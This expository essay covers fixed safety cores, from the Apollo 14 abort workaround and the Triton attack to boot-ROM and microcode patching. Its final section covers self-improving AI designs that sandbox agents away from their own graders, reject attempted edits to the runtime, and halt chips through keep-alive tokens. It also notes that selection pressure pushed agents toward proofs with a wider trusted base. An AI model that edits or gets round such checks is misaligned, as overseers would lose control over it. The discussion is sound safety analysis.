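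**A second core of different design** can protect the system when the first core fails. Suppose each core fails in one emergency in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both cores fail in one emergency in a million. If 5% of failures have a cause that disables both cores, both fail in about one in 20,000. Identical cores share every software error, as Ariane 5's two units did. Different designs share fewer errors, but they still fail together if engineers built both to the same wrong specification. One forged file can also sometimes pass two independent proof checkers.

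The lunar module had a second core of this kind, the Abort Guidance System (AGS), which could return the crew to orbit if the main guidance system failed. A backup with a different design can also help with problems other than failure of the main system. When water ran short on Apollo 13, the crew used the AGS for most of the journey home because the main system needed water to cool its gyroscopes (Centauri Dreams, 2019).

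**Physical guards** such as locks and key switches make it reasonable again to assume that only trusted people can touch the controller. They do not stop a dishonest employee or undo tampering that happened before delivery. They are also weaker when they rely on software. The Triton malware could ignore the Triconex key switch because the switch did not physically prevent a program inside the controller from writing to memory. A switch that disconnected the memory's write circuit would have been harder to bypass. Switches can also fail without an attack, as one did on Apollo 14.

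### Apollo 14

On 5 February 1971, Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell were orbiting the Moon in Apollo 14's lunar module, a few hours from landing. Mission control noticed that the module's main computer was receiving an abort command, although nobody had pressed the abort button.

The landing program was in core rope memory, in which each bit depends on whether a wire passes through a small magnetic core or around it. Workers wove the program into the hardware on the ground, so nobody could change it during the flight. According to Eyles, the computer had about 36,000 words of this fixed memory and about 2,000 words of erasable memory for values that change.

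One routine in the fixed program worked much like a safety core. Four times a second, it checked a flag in erasable memory that showed whether aborts were allowed. If they were, and the abort signal was on, it stopped the landing and started a program to fly the crew back to orbit. The false signal was harmless before the descent, but during the descent it would have ended the landing.

Four false signals occurred before the descent, according to NASA's report on the mission. They reached the main computer but not the AGS, suggesting that the fault was in one set of contacts inside the switch. Mission control asked Mitchell to tap the panel beside the button, which cleared the signal for a while, according to the transcript in *Day 5, part 3* (Woods, Feist and colleagues, 2020). The most likely cause was a loose sliver of metal, since X-rays later showed slivers in several similar switches.

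Don Eyles, a programmer at MIT, first proposed clearing the flag that allowed aborts. According to Fjeld (2009), in *Masking the Abort Discrete*, the ignition routine set the flag again 0.2 seconds after the engine started, so the crew would have had to clear it by hand in the first seconds of the burn. Until they did, a false signal would still have caused an abort.

A second value in erasable memory, the mode register, closed the gap. It held the number of the program in progress, and the abort routine did nothing if an abort program was already running. The crew could therefore disable the routine by entering an abort program's number before ignition. Other routines also read the mode register, so the full procedure had six steps:

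1. About four minutes before ignition, Mitchell changed the number in the register from 63, the landing program, to 71, an abort program.
2. The engine started at low thrust. Because the register did not contain 63, the computer would not increase the thrust after 26 seconds as usual, so Shepard pushed the throttle to full by hand.
3. Mitchell set another flag, which allowed the computer to steer the descent.
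4. Mitchell cleared the flag that allowed aborts.
5. Mitchell put 63 back in the register. Otherwise the computer would have given the landing radar too much weight at high altitude.
6. Shepard moved the throttle to minimum, which returned control of the engine to the computer.

NASA reports that engineers developed and verified the procedure within two hours. Mission control had already read the first version to the crew, and it finished reading the final one about 23 minutes before ignition. Eyles, quoted by Hack the Moon, remembered that "every keystroke had to be perfect" because the entries reached deep into the computer's memory. Shepard throttled up two seconds late, but the landing succeeded.

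The workaround disabled aborts in the main computer, so pressing the abort button would no longer start one there, even if the crew needed it. Mission control told the crew to use the AGS for any abort and gave them a sequence of 17 keystrokes to re-enable aborts in the main computer. The AGS worked during the descent but failed on the way home, as the crew approached the command module. If it had failed during the landing, a day and a half earlier, the crew would have had to type the 17 keystrokes before the main computer could abort.

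For later missions, NASA screened switches of this type with X-rays and vibration, but acknowledged that this was not foolproof. It also rewired some of them so that a single faulty contact could not trigger them. After one of these changes, a particular thruster command could fire only two thrusters instead of four. NASA left the abort switch's wiring alone and added a lockout to the computer program. A crew that used the lockout would still have to rely on the AGS for an abort.

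### When an outer layer becomes part of the core

The workaround on Apollo 14 changed the crew's protection without altering the rope memory. An abort had depended on a button and a fixed routine, but it now depended on a few words of erasable memory, the crew's typing and the AGS.

When a plant puts a firewall in front of a flawed controller, the firewall becomes part of the safety core, because the safety of everything else now depends on the firewall being correct. The controller meets its specification only if no malicious message reaches it, and the firewall keeps those messages out. The guarantee therefore depends on both the controller and the firewall, and an error in either can remove the protection.

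A firewall can become part of the safety core without anyone changing the firewall. While the controller behind it is sound, the firewall is an extra precaution, and the plant is still safe if it fails. Once someone discovers a flaw in the controller that attackers can use over the network, the firewall becomes the only protection. Staff may still treat it as ordinary office equipment that a technician can replace with a less strict device, as in Hess's example from the mailing list.

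Owners should therefore treat such a layer as carefully as the core, testing it before every change, limiting who can alter its rules and checking regularly that it still blocks what it should. The steps that people carry out need the same care, because the Triconex key was a safety measure only as long as somebody turned it back.

Adding a firewall with editable rules brings back most of the problems that freezing the core was supposed to prevent. Anyone who can edit the rules can switch off the protection, every edit requires new tests, and managers can press for exceptions. The core also becomes larger, because it now includes the firewall, which usually contains an operating system with flaws of its own. In return, the owner can adapt the combined system to new threats.

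Apollo 14 depended on being able to change its computer's memory during flight. The programmers had put the abort flag and the mode register in erasable memory and given the crew a way to write to them from a keyboard. If the flag had been a constant in the rope memory, the crew could only have tapped the panel, which might not have worked. But the Triton malware gave attackers much the same ability to change a Triconex controller's memory while it was running. On Apollo, only two astronauts and the engineers advising them by radio could use this ability. A plant that keeps a similar way to change its controller's memory has to restrict who can use it for as long as the controller is in service.

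### Controllers that have run for decades without incident

Many owners would reply that their controllers have run for 20 years without trouble and that most of these precautions are unnecessary. The public record partly supports them. Dark Reading reported that Schneider Electric's representatives knew of no other victims when they described the Triton attack. The malware's makers could not easily have used it against other plants. It contained the network address of its target, according to Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems*, and Trend Micro thinks its makers must have obtained a Triconex system to study.

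Suppose 15,000 plants have run such controllers for an average of ten years. One known attack would then amount to one in 150,000 years of operation. At that rate, a controller with ten years left would have a 1 in 15,000 chance of such an attack. A patch with even a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an equally dangerous error would make the average plant less safe, so it would be better to leave the controller alone and keep the key in RUN.

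The average may be misleading, though, because attackers choose their targets, and a refinery in a tense region is at greater risk than a small factory. There may also have been more attacks than the one we know of. The FBI dates the first use of Triton at the plant to June 2017, two months before the attackers' mistake in August. Without that mistake, the plant might still count as a site without incident.

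A clean record, if it is long enough, is better evidence about faults than about attacks. A controller that has run for 20 years may have faced only 20 real emergencies. If it handled all of them, its owner can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 14% of emergencies, which is far above the 0.1% allowed at level 3. Demonstrating 0.1% from experience alone would take about 3,000 emergencies in a row without a failure. Thousands of identical controllers could supply that many if their owners pooled their records. Such a record would be strong evidence for a plant that still runs the same process with the same equipment, because its controller will face the same conditions as before.

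The record is much weaker evidence about attackers, who can now use AI to find flaws with far less effort than they could during most of those years.

Owners of old controllers may also be unable to repeat what saved Apollo 14. The people who wrote the landing program were following the mission live and knew which words of memory to change. Gettys (2014), in *Embedded Systems Security*, warned that devices can easily outlast the organisations that made them. Schneier, in *Security Risks of Embedded Systems*, found that often no company had the incentive, expertise or even ability to patch home routers after sale. Gettys asked whether unmaintained devices should shut themselves down, and the security researcher Dan Geer similarly proposed that they expire. A safety controller that shut itself down would have to shut down its plant too, or leave it running without protection.

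## Ways to patch, replace or retire a fixed core

Owners of old controllers work around cores whose makers never planned for repairs. The designer of a new core can plan for them, but the standard advice looks contradictory. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public list of common software and hardware weaknesses that includes both a missing immutable root of trust (*CWE-1326*) and a ROM that nobody can patch (*CWE-1310*). CISA put the Siemens S7-1500 flaw in the first category. Intel employees submitted both entries on the same day in April 2020.

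The two entries conflict less than their titles suggest. CWE-1326 is about changes by attackers, and it also recommends "authenticated and authorized updates in the field" for ROM. But to distinguish the maker's changes from an attacker's, a chip has to check something, usually a signature, and some fixed code has to do the checking. MITRE acknowledges in CWE-1310 that part of the code that authenticates patches "will always be 'not patchable'". A core that accepts signed patches is therefore no longer immutable as a whole, but it still contains a smaller immutable core.

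MITRE illustrates both weaknesses with chips from HACK@DAC, a contest in which teams search for planted hardware flaws. In the 2019 chip, software could write to the boot ROM. The 2021 chip had a second ROM for patched code and a switch to choose between the two, but both settings selected the original ROM, so a patch would never have run.

### Patches stored in fuses

A circuit beside a ROM can change what the processor receives, even though the ROM's contents are fixed. According to Switchbrew's *Fuses*, the boot ROM in Nvidia's Tegra X1 sets up such a circuit at startup, using patch data stored in one-time-programmable fuses. Nvidia used this to correct the recovery-mode flaw in later Switch consoles. A later manufacturing step locks these fuses.

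The lock is a sensible precaution because the patches alter the first code the chip runs, and an attacker who could write to the fuses might install a permanent patch of their own. But the lock also limits the benefit to later buyers. Even they were exposed at first, because the corrected consoles still came with version 4.0.1 of the system software, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*. That version had a different flaw, which Nintendo had largely fixed in version 5.0.0.

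OpenTitan's developers have proposed a design that could also accept patches in the field. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes it for larger chips that contain an OpenTitan root of trust and may have no flash memory of their own. The design has two ROMs. The base ROM is the same in every chip, and nobody can patch it. The second ROM contains code for a particular chip, and patches can override it. At startup, the process is as follows:

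1. No patch is active after a reset. The base ROM looks in the fuses for the newest one.
2. It checks the patch's signature. If the signature is invalid, it tries the previous patch.
3. It copies the replacement code into working memory and loads a table of up to 32 ROM addresses into special registers.
4. It computes a digest of what it has copied and compares this with the digest from the signature check, in case something changed in between.
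5. It switches the patch on, locks the registers and starts the second ROM.

When the processor then fetches an instruction from one of the listed addresses, the hardware supplies the replacement. In the developers' example, an instruction that adds 10 becomes one that adds 11. If the correction is longer than the code it replaces, the patch inserts a jump to a routine in working memory.

Fuses limit how much the maker can correct. Each entry in the table covers between 4 and 32 bytes, so a patch can directly replace at most one kilobyte of ROM. Nobody can erase an old patch to make room for a new one. The header (4 bytes), table (256) and RSA signature (384) take up 644 bytes of each patch. An SLH-DSA signature, which would resist quantum computers, takes nearly 8 kilobytes, about 12 times as much. The developers left post-quantum signatures out of this version partly for lack of space.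 A future quantum computer could therefore help an attacker forge patches, although the attacker would still need a way to write them to the fuses.

The OpenTitan project expects manufacturers to apply most patches in the factory and advises them to rely on field patches as little as possible. Its design requires the base ROM to be "free of bugs", which the developers hope to achieve by keeping it simple. However, a researcher broke the Xbox One's boot ROM even though it was also small.

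### A small ROM and a replaceable second stage

If a chip has its own flash memory, the maker can replace a whole program instead of patching individual instructions. OpenTitan's secure boot overview describes a ROM that does a little setup, checks the signature on a second program in flash, called ROM_EXT, and starts it. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's software in the same way. Only the company that set up the chip at the factory can sign a new version of ROM_EXT, so the device's owner cannot change it.

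The flash has room for two copies of ROM_EXT. The ROM first tries the copy with the newer security version and uses the other if the first one's signature is invalid, so an interrupted update doesn't have to disable the device. Each copy has a marker showing whether it is too old to run, so attackers cannot reinstall an outdated copy, as they could with shim on PCs.

OpenTitan chips are now in use after seven years of development. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that Chromebooks containing them were on sale.

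The earlier survival model gives a rough idea of how much a smaller ROM can help. Suppose a core has three latent flaws, and moving most of its code into a second stage leaves only one of them in the ROM. With the invented discovery rate of 0.02 per year, the chance that the ROM lasts 20 years without a known flaw rises from 30% to 67%. The real gain may be smaller, because the code left in the ROM still has to read unverified data, and the Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm flaws were in code that did this.

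Designers could divide other safety cores similarly. The braking monitor described earlier could keep its rule in fixed code and read the assumed deceleration, a, from a signed settings file. The maker could then lower a for an ageing fleet without changing the rule. But anyone with the signing key could set a to 100 m/s² and effectively switch the monitor off. The fixed code would therefore still need limits on a, as it would if the car measured a itself.

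### When the update mechanism has the flaw

A mechanism for changing the core gives attackers another target. The server maker Oxide found two flaws in such mechanisms on NXP's LPC55S69, a chip it had chosen as a root of trust.

NXP included an undocumented circuit for patching the ROM in its LPC55S69 chip. Abbott (2021), in *Exploiting Undocumented Hardware Blocks in the LPC55S69*, explains that a ROM may have to be finished long before the rest of a product, and that several of NXP's patches adjusted power settings. However, even programs with no special privileges could use the circuit after startup to alter trusted functions in the ROM, including the one that checks signatures. The changes disappeared at every reset, so they did not affect startup. Developers could block access to the circuit with the chip's memory protection, but those who didn't know it existed had no reason to. Unlike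 OpenTitan's design, the chip had no way to lock the circuit until the next reset.

The following year, *Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM* (Abbott, 2022) described a flaw in the ROM code that reads signed updates. The code copied part of an update into memory before checking the signature, and without checking the size of that part. A malformed update could therefore take control of the chip even if it was unsigned. NXP had previously said that the ROM had been reviewed for vulnerabilities. It confirmed that only new versions of the chip would correct the flaw.

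AMD had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Its processors carry out some instructions using microcode, a layer of internal instructions that AMD can update after sale. Code in the processor's ROM checks AMD's signature before it loads new microcode. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD they could get past this check. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, affects server processors from 2017 onwards.

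Solar Designer (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. AMD's check of microcode signatures required a secure hash function, which has no secret key. AMD instead used a function that is safe for this purpose only if its key stays secret, and every processor needed the same key. The researchers thought that no such key could stay secret forever. AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication and kept it for several generations of processors. The Siemens S7-1500 also relied on a shared secret for a task that didn't require one.

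An attacker needs administrator rights to use the flaw. AMD lists the main risk as the loss of protection for virtual machines that use its SEV-SNP technology. Cloud customers use SEV-SNP partly to protect their data from the administrators of the computers they rent, so the attacker may be the person in charge of the machine, as with the consoles.

AMD was able to repair the check because a different update route runs earlier in the startup process. Updates to the motherboard's firmware and to a separate security processor replace the faulty routine before the main processor can load tampered microcode. If attackers had also been able to forge updates for the security processor, AMD would have needed a still earlier component to repair that, and would eventually have reached code that it cannot change.

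Distributing the repair took a long time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| 17 December 2024 | AMD gives manufacturers a fix under embargo |
| January 2025 | A manufacturer mentions the fix on a public download page |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google disclose the flaw |
| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes the details and its tools |
| April 2025 | AMD adds its newest processors to the list of affected products |
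| May 2025 | AMD's target date for the last embedded processors |

Computer owners then had to install new firmware from their machine's manufacturer. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an April guide for users of the Linux-based operating system, explains that a machine with old firmware cannot verify AMD's new signatures, so the last microcode it can use dates from October 2025. On some older versions of Linux, trying to load the new microcode could even return the processor to the outdated version in its firmware. Linux's developers needed more than a dozen changes to handle the transition, including several that corrected earlier ones. When the guide was written, Ubuntu was still preparing the changes for its older releases.

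A processor that could not load new microcode would not have had this flaw, but AMD also could not have corrected other errors in processors already sold. Whether an update channel is worth the risk depends on how likely each kind of failure is.

### Comparing a frozen core with a patchable one

A simple calculation shows which quantities matter. Suppose that a core stays in service for T years and that attackers learn of flaws in it at a constant rate of f per year. Over its life, they learn of fT flaws on average. If nobody can patch the core, each flaw remains usable until the core retires. Flaws become known at evenly distributed times, so the average flaw has T/2 years left. The expected exposure, in years, is therefore

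fT × T/2 = fT²/2.

If the maker can patch the core, each flaw is usable only for the delay d between its discovery and the installation of the patch, which gives fTd. But attackers may also take over the update channel, for example by stealing the signing key or finding a flaw in the code that checks signatures. If this happens at a rate of c per year and nobody can undo it, it adds cT²/2. The total is

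fTd + cT²/2.

The following table uses invented numbers: T is 20 years, f is 0.01 per year and d is 0.25 years.

| Source of exposure | Frozen | Patchable, c = 0.002 | Patchable, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the core | 2.00 years | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Subverted update channel | None | 0.40 years | 2.00 years |
| Total | 2.00 years | 0.45 years | 2.05 years |

The two designs are equal when c = f(1 − 2d/T), or 0.00975 with these numbers. If patches arrive quickly compared with the core's lifetime, patching is better roughly when attackers are less likely to take over the channel than to learn of a flaw in the core. A channel with a complicated parser and a widely shared key may cancel the benefit of patching.

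The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant, that owners install every patch and that no patch introduces a new flaw. It counts two simultaneous exposures as two separate years, and treats every year of exposure as equally harmful. It also leaves out failures not caused by attacks, such as worn brakes or an overflowing clock, which a patch might correct.

Assuming equal harm probably makes patching look better than it is. A flaw in a core may be hard to exploit or affect only some devices, whereas a stolen signing key can let an attacker install anything on every device. If a year with a subverted channel does five times as much harm as a year with an ordinary flaw, the patchable core with c = 0.002 scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.05, slightly worse than the frozen core.

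Assuming that nobody can undo a takeover has the opposite effect. Suppose the maker notices the takeover and restores the channel after an average of two years. The second term is then about cT × 2, so with c = 0.01 the total falls from 2.05 to 0.45 years. To restore the channel, the maker needs an independent method, such as a second key that it keeps offline.

The delay matters less with these numbers. AMD took 83 days to send its fix to manufacturers, close to the example's quarter of a year, but many owners waited much longer. Even if d is 18 months, fTd rises only from 0.05 to 0.3 years. An owner who never installs patches is as exposed as one with a frozen core, and also bears the exposure that the update channel adds.

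Faster discovery of flaws makes patching more attractive, unless it affects the channel much more than the rest of the core. If f rises tenfold after year 10, the frozen core's exposure rises from 2.0 to 6.5 years. The exposure of a patchable core with c = 0.002 rises to about 0.7 years if c stays the same, or about 1.6 years if c also rises tenfold. These results still depend on c starting well below f, and nobody has measured either rate for safety cores.

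### Geer's proposal: remote updates or a limited life

A third option is to leave the core frozen but replace it before it has much time to fail. MITRE warns that owners of devices with a flawed hardware root of trust may have to replace them anyway. Using the same invented numbers, suppose the owner replaces the core every five years with a new one in which the maker has removed all known flaws. Each of the four cores has an expected exposure of 0.01 × 5²/2 = 0.125 years, so the total over 20 years is 0.5 years. That is a quarter of the exposure of a single frozen core and nearly as low as that of the better patchable one, and it requires no update channel. However, the owner has to buy four cores and replace them on time.

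Owners often don't retire old devices, and Dan Geer wanted devices to enforce an age limit themselves. Geer was then the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, an investment company that serves US intelligence agencies. In a talk quoted in LWN's *Geer* (2013), he described a choice between having embedded devices "self destruct at some age" and installing none without remote management.

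A fuller version appears in a 2014 talk, which Kill Screen reproduces. Geer first considered giving devices a spare cryptographic algorithm. This helps only if the designers install it at both ends of a connection from the start, along with a way to turn the old one off, and the result is arguably just a single, more complicated algorithm. He therefore turned to remote updates. Without them, someone must visit every device to correct a flaw, which is usually infeasible because some devices are lost or out of reach. But skilled attackers will concentrate on the update mechanism, and once they control it they can use it to stay hidden.

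Geer concluded that a device without remote management must be guaranteed to stop working by a fixed time. A device with remote management may run indefinitely, but it must protect itself well enough to refuse a command. For a safety core, this could mean rejecting any update that exceeds fixed limits, even a correctly signed one, as in the braking example.

In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, Geer also recommended using the update mechanism regularly, both to keep it working and to give attackers a moving target. Microsoft's trouble with replacing its Secure Boot keys supports the first reason. Geer also proposed that others should be able to take over code that suppliers abandon. But if a device accepts only signed updates, and the supplier closes and nobody else has the signing key, the device becomes frozen even if others have the code.

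In May 2014, chicksdaddy presented the idea of an expiry date in *Do Embedded Systems Need a Time To Die?* on the technology forum Slashdot, and many readers disliked it. One asked how a manufacturer could choose the date. An expiry date of 2019 does not protect a device if someone finds a serious flaw in it years earlier, and if the device still has no known flaws in 2019, its owner loses a good device. Another reader replied that a date at least guarantees when the last vulnerable device will go offline. This is a reasonable answer for a large population of cheap devices, but it is less convincing for a single expensive machine, whose owner could check its condition and decide when to replace it.

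Readers who worked with industrial equipment objected to the work involved. One had installed door-access systems with as many as 21,000 card-reader panels, and said that updating the firmware on one panel took 15 to 45 minutes. Updating them all in sequence would take about 5,000 to 16,000 hours, and replacing them would presumably take longer. Others pointed out that stopping a factory's controller on an arbitrary date could be dangerous. One suggested that an expired controller should keep running but refuse to restart once switched off. The objection to this was that a power cut could then keep a plant closed for weeks while its owner waits for a replacement.

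Expiry also makes the device depend on its clock. A commenter on Slashdot (2014) asked what would happen if an attacker sent a false time to 100,000 devices. They would all shut down at once. An internal counter that cannot be set from outside would avoid this, but it needs a power source or a record of running time that lasts as long as the device. A GPS receiver that jumps back to 2008 would let an expired device keep running.

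Buyers may also distrust the reason for the date. Leichter (2015), in *OPENSSL FREAK*, predicted that they would see it as a trick to sell them a new product, and added that for many products they would be right. In an exchange quoted by Walton (2014), one participant likewise objected to devices that disable themselves as planned obsolescence, and another replied that the alternative was "planned unsafety".

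Geer (2015), in *OPENSSL FREAK*, distinguished a kill switch, which stops a device on command, from his own idea of a "keep-alive", which stops a device unless someone tells it to continue. An attacker who blocks messages can keep a vulnerable device with a kill switch running, but can shut down a device that needs a keep-alive. Stopping is usually the safer default for a home router, but clearly not for a ventilator or an aircraft's flight computer.

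ianG (2015), in *OPENSSL FREAK*, raised a milder possibility, in which an expired device loses only its network connection. A thermostat or coffee machine could then go on doing its main job. This would stop most remote attacks, but it would not help a core whose model of the world had become wrong. ianG also noted that the management interface itself might be impossible to upgrade and would therefore need a small, strong kernel, which is close to what MITRE concedes about the code that authenticates patches.

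A safety core needs different expiry rules from a router, because if the core stops, the equipment around it keeps running without protection. It would be safer for the core to stay on and withdraw permission from the system it guards. In a Simplex design, the switch could reject the primary controller after the expiry date and let the backup bring the machine to a safe stop. In a chemical plant, the safety controller could give several years of warnings, then keep protecting the current run but refuse to approve the next start after a planned shutdown.

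The expiry date must be early enough that the backup will still work. If the brakes are already weaker than the core assumes when it expires, the backup may take over too late. Designers could use the earliest date on which an assumption is known to fail, such as a clock overflow in 2038, and set a shorter limit for parts that wear out. They cannot calculate when a latent flaw will be discovered, so any limit based on that is a compromise between cost and risk.

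### What the law now requires

European lawmakers have mostly chosen to require updates rather than expiry. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and covers most products that contain software and connect to another device or a network. For products placed on the EU market from 11 December 2027, manufacturers must be able to deal with vulnerabilities through security updates, which they must distribute securely, without delay and usually free of charge. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them.

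The manufacturer chooses how long to support a product, but the period must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Products expected to last longer should get longer support, and the Act's preamble gives microprocessors and industrial control systems as examples. If the manufacturer and the authorities did not take the need for longer support seriously, an industrial controller could be supported for only five years and left uncovered for most of its life.

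lowRISC reports that the European Commission's guidance treats a chip's design, boot ROM, microcode and basic firmware as a single product when a supplier provides them together to operate the hardware. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave the boot ROM out of its assessment by calling it hardware. But the Act does not require every part of a product to be replaceable. The duty to provide for updates applies where it is relevant to the product's risks, and a manufacturer who considers it inapplicable must explain why in the technical documentation. A small fixed ROM with a replaceable second stage would probably satisfy this.

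It is less clear what happens when someone breaks the fixed part. Manufacturers have to correct, withdraw or recall products that do not meet the Act's requirements, but regulators or courts may have to decide whether a product fails them if its ROM has a flaw that nobody knew about when the product went on sale. If they decide it does, a manufacturer of millions of phones would have a strong financial reason to keep its boot ROM as small as possible.

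The Act will not help with many existing cores. Products sold before December 2027 fall under its update rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The Act also excludes cars, certified aviation equipment and medical devices, which have their own rules, so it would not have shortened the long wait for the new version of TCAS.

ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers, deals more directly with parts that cannot change. It recommends that all software in a device be securely updatable, with exceptions such as an immutable first-stage bootloader. It also allows for constrained devices, which have too little memory, power or communication capacity for some security functions. If nobody can update such a device, the manufacturer should publish the reason, a support period, and how and for how long it will replace the hardware.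 The owner should be able to isolate the device from the network and replace it.

These recommendations come from a voluntary standard, though some governments have used parts of it in law. Britain requires makers of connected consumer products to state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, but does not set a minimum length.

None of these rules adopts Geer's proposal that unsupported devices should stop working. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to tell buyers when support will end and, where technically feasible, to display a notice on the product when it does. The owner may keep using the device after that.

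## Unchangeable cores in designs for self-improving AI

Unlike the systems discussed so far, a self-improving AI changes its own code, instructions or memory to get better at its tasks, and in principle it could also change the checks that keep it safe. Researchers have therefore proposed designs in which the AI cannot alter certain parts. Some call a part immutable even though the system's owners can still repair it, so for each design it matters who could correct the fixed part if it proved wrong.

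### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical AI with no permanently fixed software. The machine may rewrite any part of its program once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary method for acting in the world, a set of axioms, a utility function and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program and whatever the designers know about the surroundings. The utility function measures success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

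While the machine goes about its work, the searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on.

Keeping the current program means continuing the search, so its utility includes the value of any better program the searcher might find later. If the axioms are consistent, a proof therefore establishes that switching now is better than waiting. The machine then runs the new program, which may replace everything except a few values that the hardware controls, such as the clock. It may even delete the proof searcher. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, so searching for proofs would waste time.

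The original standard of success still applies after the machine has replaced its original code, because the machine can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber wanted to remove the need for human effort, so the design gives people no role in correcting a mistake. If the utility function were flawed, the machine would still use it to judge any correction.

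A false axiom about the world could remove the protection completely. The machine can treat the contents of its memory, including sensor readings, as proven facts. Suppose one axiom is that a car's sensor never shows a deceleration below 7 m/s² under full braking, and worn brakes then produce a reading of 4 m/s². The machine can now prove a contradiction, and from that it can prove that any rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber notes that stating predictions as probabilities avoids some of these contradictions, because an unlikely reading doesn't contradict a prediction that allowed for it.

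Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can tell, from the fact that a system is safe today, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. The Gödel machine avoids this problem by making only the rewrites it can prove useful, though it misses some good ones as a result. A safety core could likewise reject every change that comes without a proof. The theorem therefore restricts how freely a verified system can improve, but it does not rule out the core. Gumbau Mezquita regards such methods as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness.

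### GOLEM

Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, proposed a "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture" that designers could wrap around many kinds of AI. Goertzel argued informally that such a system might keep its initial goals while becoming far more intelligent. An earlier blog post, Goertzel's *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), sets out the parts of an architecture of this kind:

| Part | Task | Can the AI replace it? |
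|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores possible future worlds by how well they fulfil the goal | No, it is outside the AI |
| Tester | Checks how well a predictor would have done on past data | No |
| Metaprogram | Chooses the replaceable programs and divides computing time among them | No |
| Predictor | Estimates what a candidate program would lead to | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
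| Operating program | Controls what the AI does | Yes |

The metaprogram chooses the operating program with the best expected score. Goertzel conjectured that if the goal includes keeping this arrangement, one could prove that the AI will keep it. The proof would assume that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and that nobody tampers with the hardware.

The fixed parts would age differently. The Tester compares predictions with what happened, so new data should eventually expose a predictor that suits only the old world. A Goal Evaluator can't be checked against new data in this way, because it scores desirability and makes no predictions. Goertzel suspected that preserving a goal is the easier problem, and that the "really hard" one is updating the goal as the world changes while keeping to its original spirit.

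A second evaluator could update the first, but the second would then need updating too. Goertzel accepts that the series must end somewhere, perhaps with a person, hard-wired code or a method for combining many people's wishes. Only the person or mechanism at the end can make repairs.

One reader, Bob Mottram, replied that any goal more elaborate than survival will eventually break down in a changing world. Goertzel tended to agree, but thought the design might need to last only long enough for people to grow gradually into something like gods themselves. Goertzel's later paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), treats controlled change in an AI's goals as an alternative to keeping them stable.

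### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, would put the fixed part in the chips that run AI. Under their plan:

1. People, with help from AI, write a formal specification of what a program must and must not do.
2. An AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The chip checks the proof and refuses to run the program if the proof is invalid.

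The AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a checker can be very small, since one has only 300 lines of code. They would use similar hardware to control drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false statement. This is true of mathematics, but a particular checker can still accept an invalid proof, as Lean's kernel did in 2026. A 300-line checker should be easier to get right, but it would still run on a processor, and a brief drop in voltage made the Xbox One's processor skip a check. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem and call for exact models of the hardware and its attackers, and for sensors that erase secret keys when they detect tampering. Their aim is hardware that is provably safe against "specified levels of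 attack", a threat model that can become outdated like any other.

The plan allows changes to the specification. For example, a "meta-contract" in secure hardware could define the vote needed to update a rule. The proof checker and the chip it runs on could not be updated unless their makers added a way to do so, and owners would have to replace faulty chips.

Two other proposals would limit how long an AI program can run, though the hardware that guards it may stay in service. A program could carry an expiry date, which the chip would enforce with a secure clock. Or a chip could need a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens, so that their issuer could stop every dependent AI by halting the supply. This is essentially Geer's "keep-alive" applied to AI. If somebody finds a flaw in the proof checker, the issuer could keep the chips idle by withholding tokens until replacements arrive,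 unless the same flaw lets a program run without tokens.

### Fixed graders for self-modifying agents

In 2026, researchers built working systems in which AI agents rewrite much of their own software but cannot write to the part that grades them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with theorem-proving agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*. Their fixed "trusted runtime" checks proofs with Lean, scores the agents and manages the test problems. The agents may change everything else, including their prompts, their tools and their procedure for changing themselves. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems not used in its development, compared with 12.7% for the initial agent.

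The runtime ignores the agents' reports of their own success. It combines the original theorem with the agent's proof and has Lean check the result. It rejects proofs that contain placeholders or commands that could substitute an easier theorem. The agents' code runs in separate processes on a copy of their files, and the runtime reverts or rejects any attempted change to its own files.

The researchers can repair this core between experiments by installing a newer version of Lean. They used version 4.30.0, which predates the summer's soundness repairs and may still have contained some of the errors they fixed. Successful agents began to use the command `native_decide`, which saves time but relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The rules allowed this, but choosing agents by the number of problems they solved had favoured proofs that depend on more code being correct.

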